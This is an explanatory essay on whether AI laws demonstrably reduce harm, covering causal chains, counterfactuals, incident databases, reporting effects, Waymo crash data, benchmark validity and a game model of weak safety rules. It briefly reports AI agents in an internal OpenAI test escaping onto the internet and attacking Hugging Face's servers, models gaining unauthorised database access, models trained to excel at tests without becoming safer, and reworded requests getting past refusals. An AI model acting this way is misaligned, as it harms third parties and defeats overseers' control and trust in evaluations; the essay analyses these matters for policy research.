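# Can Evidence Show That AI Regulation Reduces Harm?

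## The question and the chain from a law to less harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws and binding rules that governments apply to AI systems and to the people and companies that build or use them. Most of these laws address a particular harm, such as a hiring program that passes over qualified women or a fake nude photograph of a schoolgirl. Some address large accidents that have not happened yet. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. *From Proposal to Passage* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), which counts only laws that affect private companies that develop or deploy AI, lists 27 state laws and one federal law for 2023 to 2025.

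Few researchers have tested whether these laws reduce the harms they target. Passing a law isn't evidence that it does, because a law can pass and have no effect. Curl and Rozenshtein note, for example, that federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes. A drop in recorded harm after a law takes effect doesn't show that the law caused it, since harm may already have been falling or victims may have stopped reporting it. A law can also work while total harm rises, if AI use grows faster than the law makes each use safer.

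### The links in the chain

A law reduces harm through several steps, any of which can fail even if the others hold. After the legislature passes the law, officials write a rule that covers the harm. An agency enforces the rule, and the people and firms under it comply. Complying changes what they do, the change reduces the harm, and the harm does not reappear at another company or in another country.

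A rule can miss an incident because of how it is worded. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI got onto the internet without authorisation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). OpenAI could therefore have complied fully with SB 53 without telling the state about the attack. The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it.

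New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, is an example of failed enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

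Some firms may disobey even an active enforcer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law on intimate images shared without the subject's consent, gave online platforms a year to set up a removal process. When the year ended in May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, warned 12 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, to "immediately come into compliance" (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). The operator of such a site presumably has less to lose by ignoring a federal agency than Meta does.

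A firm can also obey a law without changing how it uses AI. Local Law 144 requires an employer to have its hiring tool audited and to publish the result, but it doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool that did badly.

A law can also change behaviour without reducing the harm much. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. If a girl's whole school saw a fake nude of her before she filed the request, deleting it within an hour may spare her very little.

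The last possibility is displacement, in which harm moves instead of ending. The European Union has banned nudify apps since 2 December 2026. Someone who can no longer find such an app may download a free image model and run it on a home computer, where no regulator will see it. The number of apps on the market would then fall much further than the number of victims.

Because the steps multiply, a law that does fairly well at each one can still have a small effect. Suppose a rule covers 60 percent of some harm, firms that comply cause 70 percent of the covered harm, compliance removes half of what those firms cause, and a third of the prevented harm moves elsewhere. Total harm falls by 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 2/3, or 14 percent. These numbers are invented, and the 70 percent is probably too high, since the firms that comply tend to be the careful ones. If they cause only 30 percent of the covered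 harm, total harm falls by just 6 percent. A researcher would then have to detect a 6 percent change in something that may vary by more than that from year to year.

For the same reason, evidence about one link doesn't show that the whole chain holds. For example, a count of published audits helps show whether employers obey the law, but three more links must hold before the law reduces harm.

### What would have happened anyway

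Suppose the police in some state record 1,000 complaints about fake sexual images in the year before a law and 900 in the year after. Whether the law helped depends on how many complaints they would have recorded in the second year without it. This number is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. If it was 1,300, because the software was getting better and cheaper, the law prevented 400 complaints. If it was 800, because app stores had removed the worst apps, the law added 100 complaints, perhaps because publicity about it encouraged victims to come forward.

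Researchers estimate the counterfactual from a control group of people, firms or places not subject to the law. The estimate becomes less reliable the more this group differs from the one subject to the law, and places do not adopt laws at random. Suppose states with a law on hiring algorithms see 8 discrimination complaints per 10,000 job applications, and states without one see 12. The law seems to have cut complaints by a third. But states that pass such laws may already have had strong civil-rights agencies and cautious employers, and their rate may have been 8 before the law. In that case the law did not cause the difference. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when another factor influences both who gets the law and how much harm there is.

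A line of algebra separates the two things. Let Y₁ be the harm in a place with the law and Y₀ the harm in the same place without it. A simple comparison gives

average Y₁ in regulated places − average Y₀ in unregulated places,

and this equals the sum of two parts:

(average Y₁ − average Y₀, both in regulated places) + (average Y₀ in regulated places − average Y₀ in unregulated places).

The first bracketed term is the effect of the law. The second is the gap that would have existed without the law, which is confounding. In the hiring example, the effect is 0 and the gap is −4, but the comparison gives only their sum.

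Random assignment makes the gap zero on average. If a coin toss decides which firms fall under a rule, the result is unrelated to a firm's size, its honesty, the quality of its lawyers or any trait that researchers didn't think to measure, so the two groups would, on average, have had the same harm without the rule. Some difference will remain by chance in any one trial, but statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be, and it shrinks as the number of firms grows. It is small with thousands of firms, but with only fifty states it can easily be larger than a 6 percent effect.

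Legislatures rarely assign laws at random. A statute normally binds everyone in a jurisdiction from the same day, although an agency could choose at random which firms to inspect first. Researchers who cannot randomise look for a natural experiment, in which a law reaches some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the harm.

### Why AI laws are harder to study than most

These problems affect research on any law. AI adds others, starting with how fast the technology changes. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which had been hypothetical risks until then. Anyone who compares incidents in 2025 with incidents in 2026 is therefore comparing two technologies as well as two legal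 regimes, and would expect more incidents in 2026 whatever California did. The report also says that lawmakers may entrench a bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. How much proof a government should want before it acts is a separate dispute.

Firms also change what they do before a law takes effect. Platforms knew the date of the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act a year ahead, and in the final week the FTC's chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). A platform that built its removal tool in January 2026 would show no change on 19 May, when the duty began. A study comparing outcomes before and after that date would count the improvement in the "before" period and so understate the law's effect. Using the signing date instead would include early changes in the "after" period, but also months in which most platforms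 may have done nothing.

Comparing states is also difficult because a frontier developer that rewrites its safety procedures for California will usually sell the same model, under the same procedures, in Texas. Texans then get most of any benefit, which makes Texas a poor control group. A comparison of the two states could show no difference even if SB 53 had greatly changed the industry. The EU's AI Act reaches even further, since it applies to companies anywhere whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Illinois and New York have also enacted frontier laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), which leaves fewer states without such laws to compare with California.

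The term "AI regulation" covers laws that have little in common. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six groups, including disinformation and psychological harm, and the possible targets of a law into seven, from chip designers to end users. Some practices fall into several harm groups. For example, a shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade privacy, raise costs and discriminate by race. A legislator could therefore learn something about bias audits from a good study of their use in hiring, but almost nothing about incident reports from frontier developers. Whether regulation reduces harm has to be answered separately for each law, or at least for each type of law.

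### The laws and their dates

Four laws now in force differ enough in age and target to serve as the main test cases.

- Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to conduct and publish an audit, which *Null Compliance* (2024) describes as a narrow test for unequal outcomes by race and gender.
- The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or synthetic, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, explain, and requires platforms to remove such images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.
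- The EU AI Act prohibits some practices, places duties on makers of general-purpose models, requires disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and will regulate "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing, according to the law firm Cooley.
- SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations, in the summary of the law firm Latham & Watkins.

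The table gives the age of each duty on 5 December 2026, along with the main duties still to come.

| Duty | Start | Time in force |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144: bias audits | July 2023 | 3 years 5 months |
| EU AI Act: first prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 22 months |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: criminal ban | 19 May 2025 | 18 months |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 16 months |
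| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 11 months |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: 48-hour removal | 19 May 2026 | 6 months |
| EU AI Act: chatbot and deepfake disclosure (new systems) | 2 August 2026 | 4 months |
| EU AI Act: ban on nudify apps | 2 December 2026 | 3 days |
| Colorado: notice and human review of automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | not yet |
| New York State: RAISE Act on frontier models | 1 January 2027 | not yet |
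| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | not yet |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2028 | not yet |

The EU's high-risk duties would have been the broadest test, and those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Industry and member governments objected that the technical standards firms needed to show compliance did not exist yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates final approval of the postponement to 29 June 2026, five weeks before the original start date. Some companies had surely begun to prepare by then, so European hiring software may already have changed because of rules that do not apply until the end of 2027.

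Colorado went further with a 2024 act that would have required developers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, with risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026, then repealed those provisions in May before they took effect, so nobody can measure what they would have done. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the replacement gives people notice of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, an explanation within 30 days if the decision goes against them, and a right to ask for human review. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the replacement too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

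Laws already in force keep changing too. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. SB 53 may therefore change soon. In New York City, enforcement of Local Law 144 can change even if its text stays the same. The city agency responsible for it has had a new commissioner since early 2026 and has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general. A study that treated the years since July 2023 as one uniform period could average together periods of lax and strict enforcement.

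## Measuring harm from AI

To test any of these laws, a researcher needs a number that falls when, and only when, the harm falls. For most harms from AI, nobody collects one. People who argue about AI laws rely instead on indirect measures, all of which a law can change without changing how many people get hurt. These include counts of news stories, complaints, survey answers, police and bank records, and models' scores on safety tests.

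### Databases built from news reports

Two public databases track AI incidents of all kinds. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and human editors review each submission. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the database's count at 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that scans news in many languages. The monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. That average is about ten times the AI Incident Database's monthly rate for 2025, so the number of incidents reported depends heavily on which database is used.

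Incident counts have kept growing. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new entries in the AI Incident Database from November 2025 to January 2026, and Atherton's later roundup reports 148 from May to July. These are the dates when incidents were entered, and the events happened earlier. Editors also keep adding old cases to past years. Counts for the most recent months therefore tend to be too low, and a law that has just taken effect can seem to be working because editors have not yet added recent incidents.

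The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the OECD produces the larger count. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, where harm occurred; hazards, where harm could plausibly have occurred; and everything else. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and then began to reclassify its older entries. Until it finishes, a difference between 2023 and 2025 may partly reflect the change of method. The monitor is also likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it may count a long scandal more than once.

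Both databases depend on what journalists write about. If a biased program rejects a woman's job application, she will probably never know why, and neither will a reporter. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and well-known cases. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of AI risks varies with country and political leaning. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain a larger share of coverage over time while others lose it. The OECD says that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents.

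Incidents also vary in size. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke about scammers who used deepfake videos of him to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Some sent money. A database may count all of these scams as one incident, and count a chatbot that insulted one customer as one incident too. If a law halved the number of people who fell for such scams, the database could still show one incident.

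A law can raise incident counts even if harm doesn't change. The debate over it may prompt reporters to look for cases. The law can also change what counts as an incident, because the OECD's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. For example, if a Colorado lender uses an algorithm to reject an applicant and gives no explanation, that may not be an incident in December 2026 but could be one in January 2027, when the state's new duties begin.

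### The reporting effect

Suppose AI tools cause 1,000 harms of some kind in a year, and 10 percent of the victims report them, so the authorities have 100 records. A law then sets up a hotline, publicises it and makes the tools somewhat safer. The next year there are 700 harms, and 25 percent of the victims report them, which gives 175 records. The number of records has risen by 75 percent even though harm has fallen by 30 percent.

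The general relation is

records = harms × share reported,

so the record changes by the product of the two changes, here 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. The error can run the other way too. If a law fines companies for each incident they disclose, they may disclose half as many, and 1,000 harms that used to leave 100 records will leave 50. Incident reports that a law requires companies to file are open to this problem as well.

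Researchers can correct for the effect if they know what share of cases was reported in each of the two years. For car crashes, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates from insurance data, a national phone survey and other sources that 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. To make a similar estimate for AI fakes, researchers would need to ask a large sample of people whether anyone had made a fake nude of them and, if so, whether they told the police, a school or a platform. They would need to run the survey both before and after the law.

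### Complaints, surveys and official statistics

Complaints give an agency dates and details it can check, but they are a weak measure of harm because they come only from people who know about the harm, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. A new law tends to make the measure weaker. Removal requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, started from zero and could only rise, whatever was happening to the number of images. A platform could later lower its own count by making the request form hard to find. In hiring, a law that requires employers to tell rejected applicants that software was involved gives those applicants a new reason to complain, so complaints could rise sharply even while discrimination falls.

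Victim surveys find part of the harm that complaints miss, because researchers ask people directly. A girl who told nobody about a fake photograph of herself may mention it in a survey, but only if she knows it exists. Most victims of a biased hiring tool don't know it harmed them, so they neither complain nor report it in a survey. The law can also change how people answer. After a campaign that teaches teenagers that fake nudes are a crime, more of them may mention an episode they would once have called a joke.

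Surveys of uncommon harms also need to be very large. If 1 percent of people suffer some harm in a year, a survey of 10,000 will find about 100 of them, give or take 20 by chance. Suppose a law reduces the harm by 14 percent, as in the invented chain of steps in the previous section. The next survey would find about 86, a drop that chance alone could easily produce. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, a researcher would have to survey about 74,000 people before the law and another 74,000 after it.

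Some researchers survey companies instead. In a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8 percent of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55 percent over the same two years. These figures are compatible, but someone could cite the first to claim that AI harm was flat, or either of the others to claim that it was soaring. Companies with better monitoring will also report more incidents because they detect more of them.

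Official statistics on crashes, fraud losses or deaths are older than AI laws, so they give researchers years of data from before a law, usually collected on the same form. But the form seldom records whether AI was involved. When the retailer Joann Fabrics went bankrupt in 2025, scammers put up imitation shops, and security experts said that AI tools make such sites much easier to build. A defrauded customer's bank would record a disputed card payment but not how the scammer built the website. If AI were behind a tenth of all fraud losses and a law halved that part, the total would fall by 5 percent, and a recession or a new type of card could easily hide the change.

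Adding a box for AI on report forms helps later studies, but the year it is added can't be used for comparison, because recorded AI fraud jumps from zero. A law that makes banks refund victims of voice-cloning scams also affects the records, because more victims will report the scams and some people who lost money in another way may say they heard a cloned voice.

### Exposure, and whether to use the total or the rate

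Even a perfect count of harms would not show how much people use AI. Suppose harms rise from 1,000 to 1,400 in a year in which uses double from 10 million to 20 million. Total harms rise by 40 percent, but the rate falls from 10 to 7 per 100,000 uses. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of usage data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Without that data, Santoro argues, a doubling of reported harms could reflect more failures, better reporting, better detection or twice as much deployment.

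The law should be judged by comparing the actual number of harms with the number there would have been without it. That second number depends on how much people would have used the technology without the law. If use would have doubled anyway, the old rate would have produced 2,000 harms, so by lowering the rate to 7 the law prevented 600. If use doubled only because the law reassured nervous customers, there would have been 1,000 harms without it, so the law added 400. The rate helps to estimate how many harms there would have been without the law, but a lower rate does not by itself mean that the law succeeded.

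For some laws, the rate of harm per use is not a useful measure. Almost every use of a nudify app is harmful, so the rate would stay near 100 percent even if the EU's ban eliminated nine-tenths of the use. A ban is meant to reduce a practice, so the right measure is total harm. Most uses of hiring software or cars, however, do some good, and a law that reduced harm only by discouraging people from using them would also reduce those benefits, which total harm doesn't measure.

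A rate can also fall because harmless use grows. If 10 million people start asking a chatbot for recipes, fewer suicidal users get dangerous advice per million conversations, even though suicidal users are no safer than before. The denominator should therefore include only uses in which the harm could occur, such as conversations with users in distress.

Such a denominator is hard to get. Almost all Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but Santoro points out that nobody knows how many decisions AI influences, because employers don't have to disclose this and vendors don't publish their volumes. For deepfakes, there isn't even an agreed unit. One could count the files made, the people who saw them, or the occasions when they might do damage.

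Harm rates in hospitals depend on which unit of AI use is counted, and there are several to choose from. Santoro lists three: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A hospital with 20 injuries in a year, 1 million outputs, 50,000 assisted decisions and 10,000 encounters would have 2 injuries per 100,000 outputs, 40 per 100,000 decisions or 200 per 100,000 encounters. If a software update halved the total number of outputs by removing background ones, the rate per output would double with no change for patients. Patients are also harmed in hospitals without AI, so even a well-chosen rate needs a comparison with unassisted care.

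The OECD has measured AI incidents relative to AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of data from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, reports that incidents are increasing in number but stable relative to all the AI-related events the monitor detects. The monitor's website describes them as a falling share of all AI news. This comparison gives some protection against mistaking a boom in AI coverage for a boom in harm, but the amount of news doesn't measure how much AI is used. If newspapers print more stories about AI companies' stock prices, incidents become a smaller share of AI news without any reduction in harm.

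### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the main exception. Crashes are easy to recognise, operators know how far their cars have driven, and NHTSA requires operators to report even minor crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel.

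| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Both figures come from public data, so anyone can redo the calculation.

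Much of the work is in making the crash rates for Waymo and human drivers comparable. Police record a crash between two cars once, whereas a fleet operator counts its own car, so the human rate must also count crashed vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so using the smaller number would make human drivers look much safer than they are. Location makes an even bigger difference. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the relevant streets of San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive.

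Reporting also affects this comparison. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82, which is still large. The 32 percent figure is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities.

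The comparison has other limits. Waymo, which sells the rides, did the analysis itself, although it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The figures cover surface streets, not motorways, in cities with little snow, and do not adjust for the time of day. The human group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars probably explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent below those for all cars and 90 percent below those for recent models. Waymo also says that it hasn't driven enough miles, at 271 million, for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. A study of a rarer harm, with nothing like a mileage record, is therefore very unlikely to succeed.

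This evidence compares two kinds of driver, both subject to whatever rules applied, so it doesn't test a law. To test a safety rule, researchers would compare the same rates for driverless cars under the rule and driverless cars outside it. The data exist because a regulator ordered companies to report, and they depend on the regulator's choices. NHTSA dropped the postcode from its form in June 2025 and restored it that September, which left a gap for anyone studying differences between neighbourhoods.

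The mileage data also make it easier to estimate whether Waymo's cars reduce the total number of crashes. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80 percent before its cars caused a net rise in crashes. That calculation is loose, because at 18 percent of the human rate, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes went up. However, a ride that replaces a bus trip or an evening at home may not replace a car journey, and those miles add crashes. Whether the total falls depends on what passengers would otherwise have done, which the crash reports don't show.

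### Whether benchmarks can stand in for harm

A regulator deciding about a model before its release has no injuries to count and must use a surrogate. The usual one is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) catalogues nearly 800 candidate measures from work on AI ethics and maps them to the hazards and harms they concern. The ratios in New York City's bias audits are also surrogates, because they describe a tool's outputs and not what happened to an applicant.

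*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI benchmarks, though often compared with car crash tests, don't support conclusions about untested cases the way crash tests do. Engineers know the physics of crashes, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at 60. Researchers have no such theory for language models. They don't know which features of a request determine whether a model refuses it, so a model that refuses a request in a test may comply when the request is reworded. Models can also learn shortcuts, which are patterns that go with the right answer in the test but not outside it. The paper concludes that approval based on benchmarks would certify unsafe systems.

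Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a benchmark built around government rules and company policies, and produced 20 versions of each. The versions differed in details such as capital letters and the phrasing of the instruction, but not in what they asked for. Eleven models gave 35,200 answers, which another model graded. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20. Some models refused one version of a request about suicide or drug smuggling but gave instructions in response to another.

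This is good evidence against treating a pass as a guarantee, but weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that benchmark performance is a poor proxy for real-world performance. The experiment compared scores only with other scores, not with harm to users. The models were fairly small (7 to 70 billion parameters) and well behind the best systems now on the market. Some of the variation may come from inconsistent grading. A range of 5 points is also only 8 requests out of 160, and a regulator could deal with it by testing many wordings and using the average or the worst result.

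The best reply to the paper starts from the claim that a score is meant to support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is evidence that it can solve such problems, but not that it reasons like an expert mathematician. Likewise, a refusal rate over thousands of varied requests for bomb-making instructions is decent evidence of how often a model refuses requests of that type, which may be useful to a regulator. A surrogate has to predict harm better than a guess would, but it doesn't have to guarantee anything about the next case. Researchers can test a surrogate by checking whether models with better scores go on to cause fewer injuries per million relevant conversations.

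The reply refutes the claim that benchmarks are useless to regulators. But it doesn't make them evidence that a law reduced harm, because checking them requires the data on injuries and use that are missing. Until someone checks a given benchmark against such data, a rise in its scores after a law passes shows only that models score better on it.

A law can also weaken a benchmark by relying on it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes how developers learn what evaluators look for, so that models excel at the test without becoming safer. If market access depends on a score, companies have a strong incentive to train for it. Scores already vary considerably with test conditions. In one set of safety tests that Stanford HAI describes, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use, but all the models did worse when testers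 tried to break their safeguards. Companies are also hard to compare because few developers publish results on the same safety benchmarks.

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, add that test questions leak into training data, that models soon reach near-perfect scores, and that a fixed test leaves out how people actually use a system. They recommend pilots, randomised trials and continued measurement after deployment. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, also argue for field tests, in which ordinary people use a system in its normal setting. They distinguish a system's immediate output, which is all that benchmarks capture, from its later effects, such as a change in what users do. But field tests require access to the system. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose draft licence for an AI product forbade any "test or review" of it. The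 school got the restriction removed at the last minute, but a smaller customer might not have noticed it.

### Harms that a rule causes

A measure that covers only the harm a law targets will make every strict law look good, because it leaves out any harm the law causes. A platform that deletes every image within an hour of a complaint will score well on removing intimate images. It will also delete news photographs, satire and pictures that consenting adults posted of themselves, including some that a rival or former partner reported out of spite. A count of removals includes both the justified and the wrongful ones.

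Appeals are a poor guide to the number of mistakes because many people don't notice that a post has gone or don't bother to appeal. A better method is to have independent reviewers judge a random sample of removals, and another of the requests that the platform refused. If reviewers found that 50 of 1,000 sampled removals were wrongful, a platform with 200,000 removals would have made about 10,000 wrongful ones. Deciding how many wrongful removals are as bad as one fake nude left online is a matter of values, so a study should report the two numbers separately and let readers weigh them.

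Harm from delaying AI is harder to see, because the victims don't know that the delay harmed them. Suppose a licensing rule keeps driverless cars from driving 10 million miles in a city, and people drive those miles themselves. If the injury rates in the table held there, the rule would lead to about 31 additional injury crashes. Nobody would report these crashes as AI incidents, and a database of AI harms would show an improvement. The same problem arises when an employer drops a hiring program because of an audit rule and goes back to managers who discriminate more. The rule could also reduce discrimination, if the program discriminated more than the managers. Either way, the measure has to cover all crashes or all hiring decisions, not just those involving AI.

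### A common system for tracking harm

In November 2026, as Washington debated whether to slow AI development, Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas proposed a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms (*The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, 2026). Both parts of this proposal address faults in current counts. With one definition, two databases could no longer differ tenfold because of their methods. Independent verification would make it harder for companies to leave out their own worst cases, and would catch false complaints.

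Someone still has to classify the cases, and language models may be able to do much of that work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers at sorting reports from the AI Incident Database. But standard forms and inspectors cannot capture harms that no one reported, so the system would also need regular victim surveys. It would need figures on AI use too, which companies hold and may regard as trade secrets. If the system began on the same day as a new law, it would have no data from before the law for comparison.

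### What a good measure needs

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities*, borrow from social-science measurement theory, in which researchers first define precisely what they mean by a concept and only then choose a way to score it. For a study of an AI law, the definition should describe the injury and not the offence, so that it stays the same when the law changes. A good measure would also meet these conditions:

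- Collection starts well before firms begin preparing for the law, and the method stays the same afterwards.
- Researchers can estimate what share of cases goes unrecorded, separately for each period.
- There is a count of the uses in which the harm could occur.
- The data show how many people were hurt and how badly.
- Those who stand to gain from a good result don't control the data, or outsiders can check them.
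- There are enough cases to detect an effect of the size that the law could plausibly have.
- The data include harm that moves elsewhere and harm that the rule itself causes.

Crash data for driverless cars meet nearly all the requirements on this list, except on deaths. News databases and complaints meet few of them for intimate deepfakes and biased hiring. A survey that began now could still measure changes in either harm, but it is too late to collect a baseline for the TAKE IT DOWN Act or Local Law 144. Researchers have less than four weeks to collect one for Colorado's new duties and almost a year for the EU's rules on stand-alone high-risk systems.

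## Models of how safety rules change developers' behaviour

Until better data exist, researchers can use formal models to work out how companies might respond to a rule. A model sets out what each company can choose and what it earns, and the modeller derives the choices that no company would want to change. This shows that an effect is possible and which assumptions produce it, but not how often those assumptions hold. Most of these models concern the danger that a rule for one party leads another to take less care. For example, drivers may take more risks in safer cars, and the maker of an AI model may do less safety work if the law requires its customers to do more.

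### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer, G, trains a model, and a specialist, D, adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled this chain as a game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a revised version in July 2026 (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026).

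In the simplest form of the game, safety is a single number that starts at 0. G raises it to b₀, and D then raises it to b₁, the safety of the finished product. Safer products earn more, so revenue is r·b₁, of which G gets a share d. Each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds, so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. The companies earn:

G: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

D: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

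Suppose r = 2, both cost factors are 1 and the companies split revenue equally. G then earns b₁ − b₀², and D earns b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

The calculation starts with D's choice because D moves last. One more unit of safety brings D 1 in revenue and costs it 2(b₁ − b₀), so D adds 0.5, whatever level G chose. G can foresee this and expects to earn b₀ + 0.5 − b₀², so it chooses b₀ = 0.5, where its earnings are highest. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 1, and each company earns 0.75.

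A law requiring D to bring the product's safety to at least 0.8 would lower its final safety from 1 to 0.8. G could invest nothing, because D would have to reach 0.8 anyway, and G would earn 0.8 instead of 0.75. D would spend 0.64 to earn 0.8, leaving it 0.16, which is still better than dropping the product.

G cuts back because, under the law, the first 0.3 of safety it adds no longer makes the finished product safer. The product ends up at 0.8 regardless, so G's contribution only saves D some work. Without the law, everything G adds makes the product safer and so brings in revenue.

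Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. With these numbers, it happens only if the minimum is between 0.75 and 1. G earns more by carrying on as before if the minimum is lower than that, and the product has to be safer than it was without the law if the minimum is higher. Backfiring is therefore a risk when the minimum is slightly below what companies already achieve. A regulator might well choose such a minimum because the industry would have little reason to object.

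Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this form has some weak minimum that backfires, provided both companies get a share of the revenue. The 2026 version extends the proof to products with two qualities, safety and performance, as long as the companies would invest in both qualities without a rule. But the proof shows only that at least one such minimum exists, and the range of minimums that backfire can be small. If G received a fifth of the revenue in the example above, only minimums between 0.9 and 1 would backfire.

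### Standards for both companies

Laufer and colleagues also found that adequate standards for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. The table applies their formulas to the same example.

| Minimum safety required | G invests | Final safety | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from D | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 2 from D | 0.59 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0 |
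| 1 from G | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 from G and 2 from D | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

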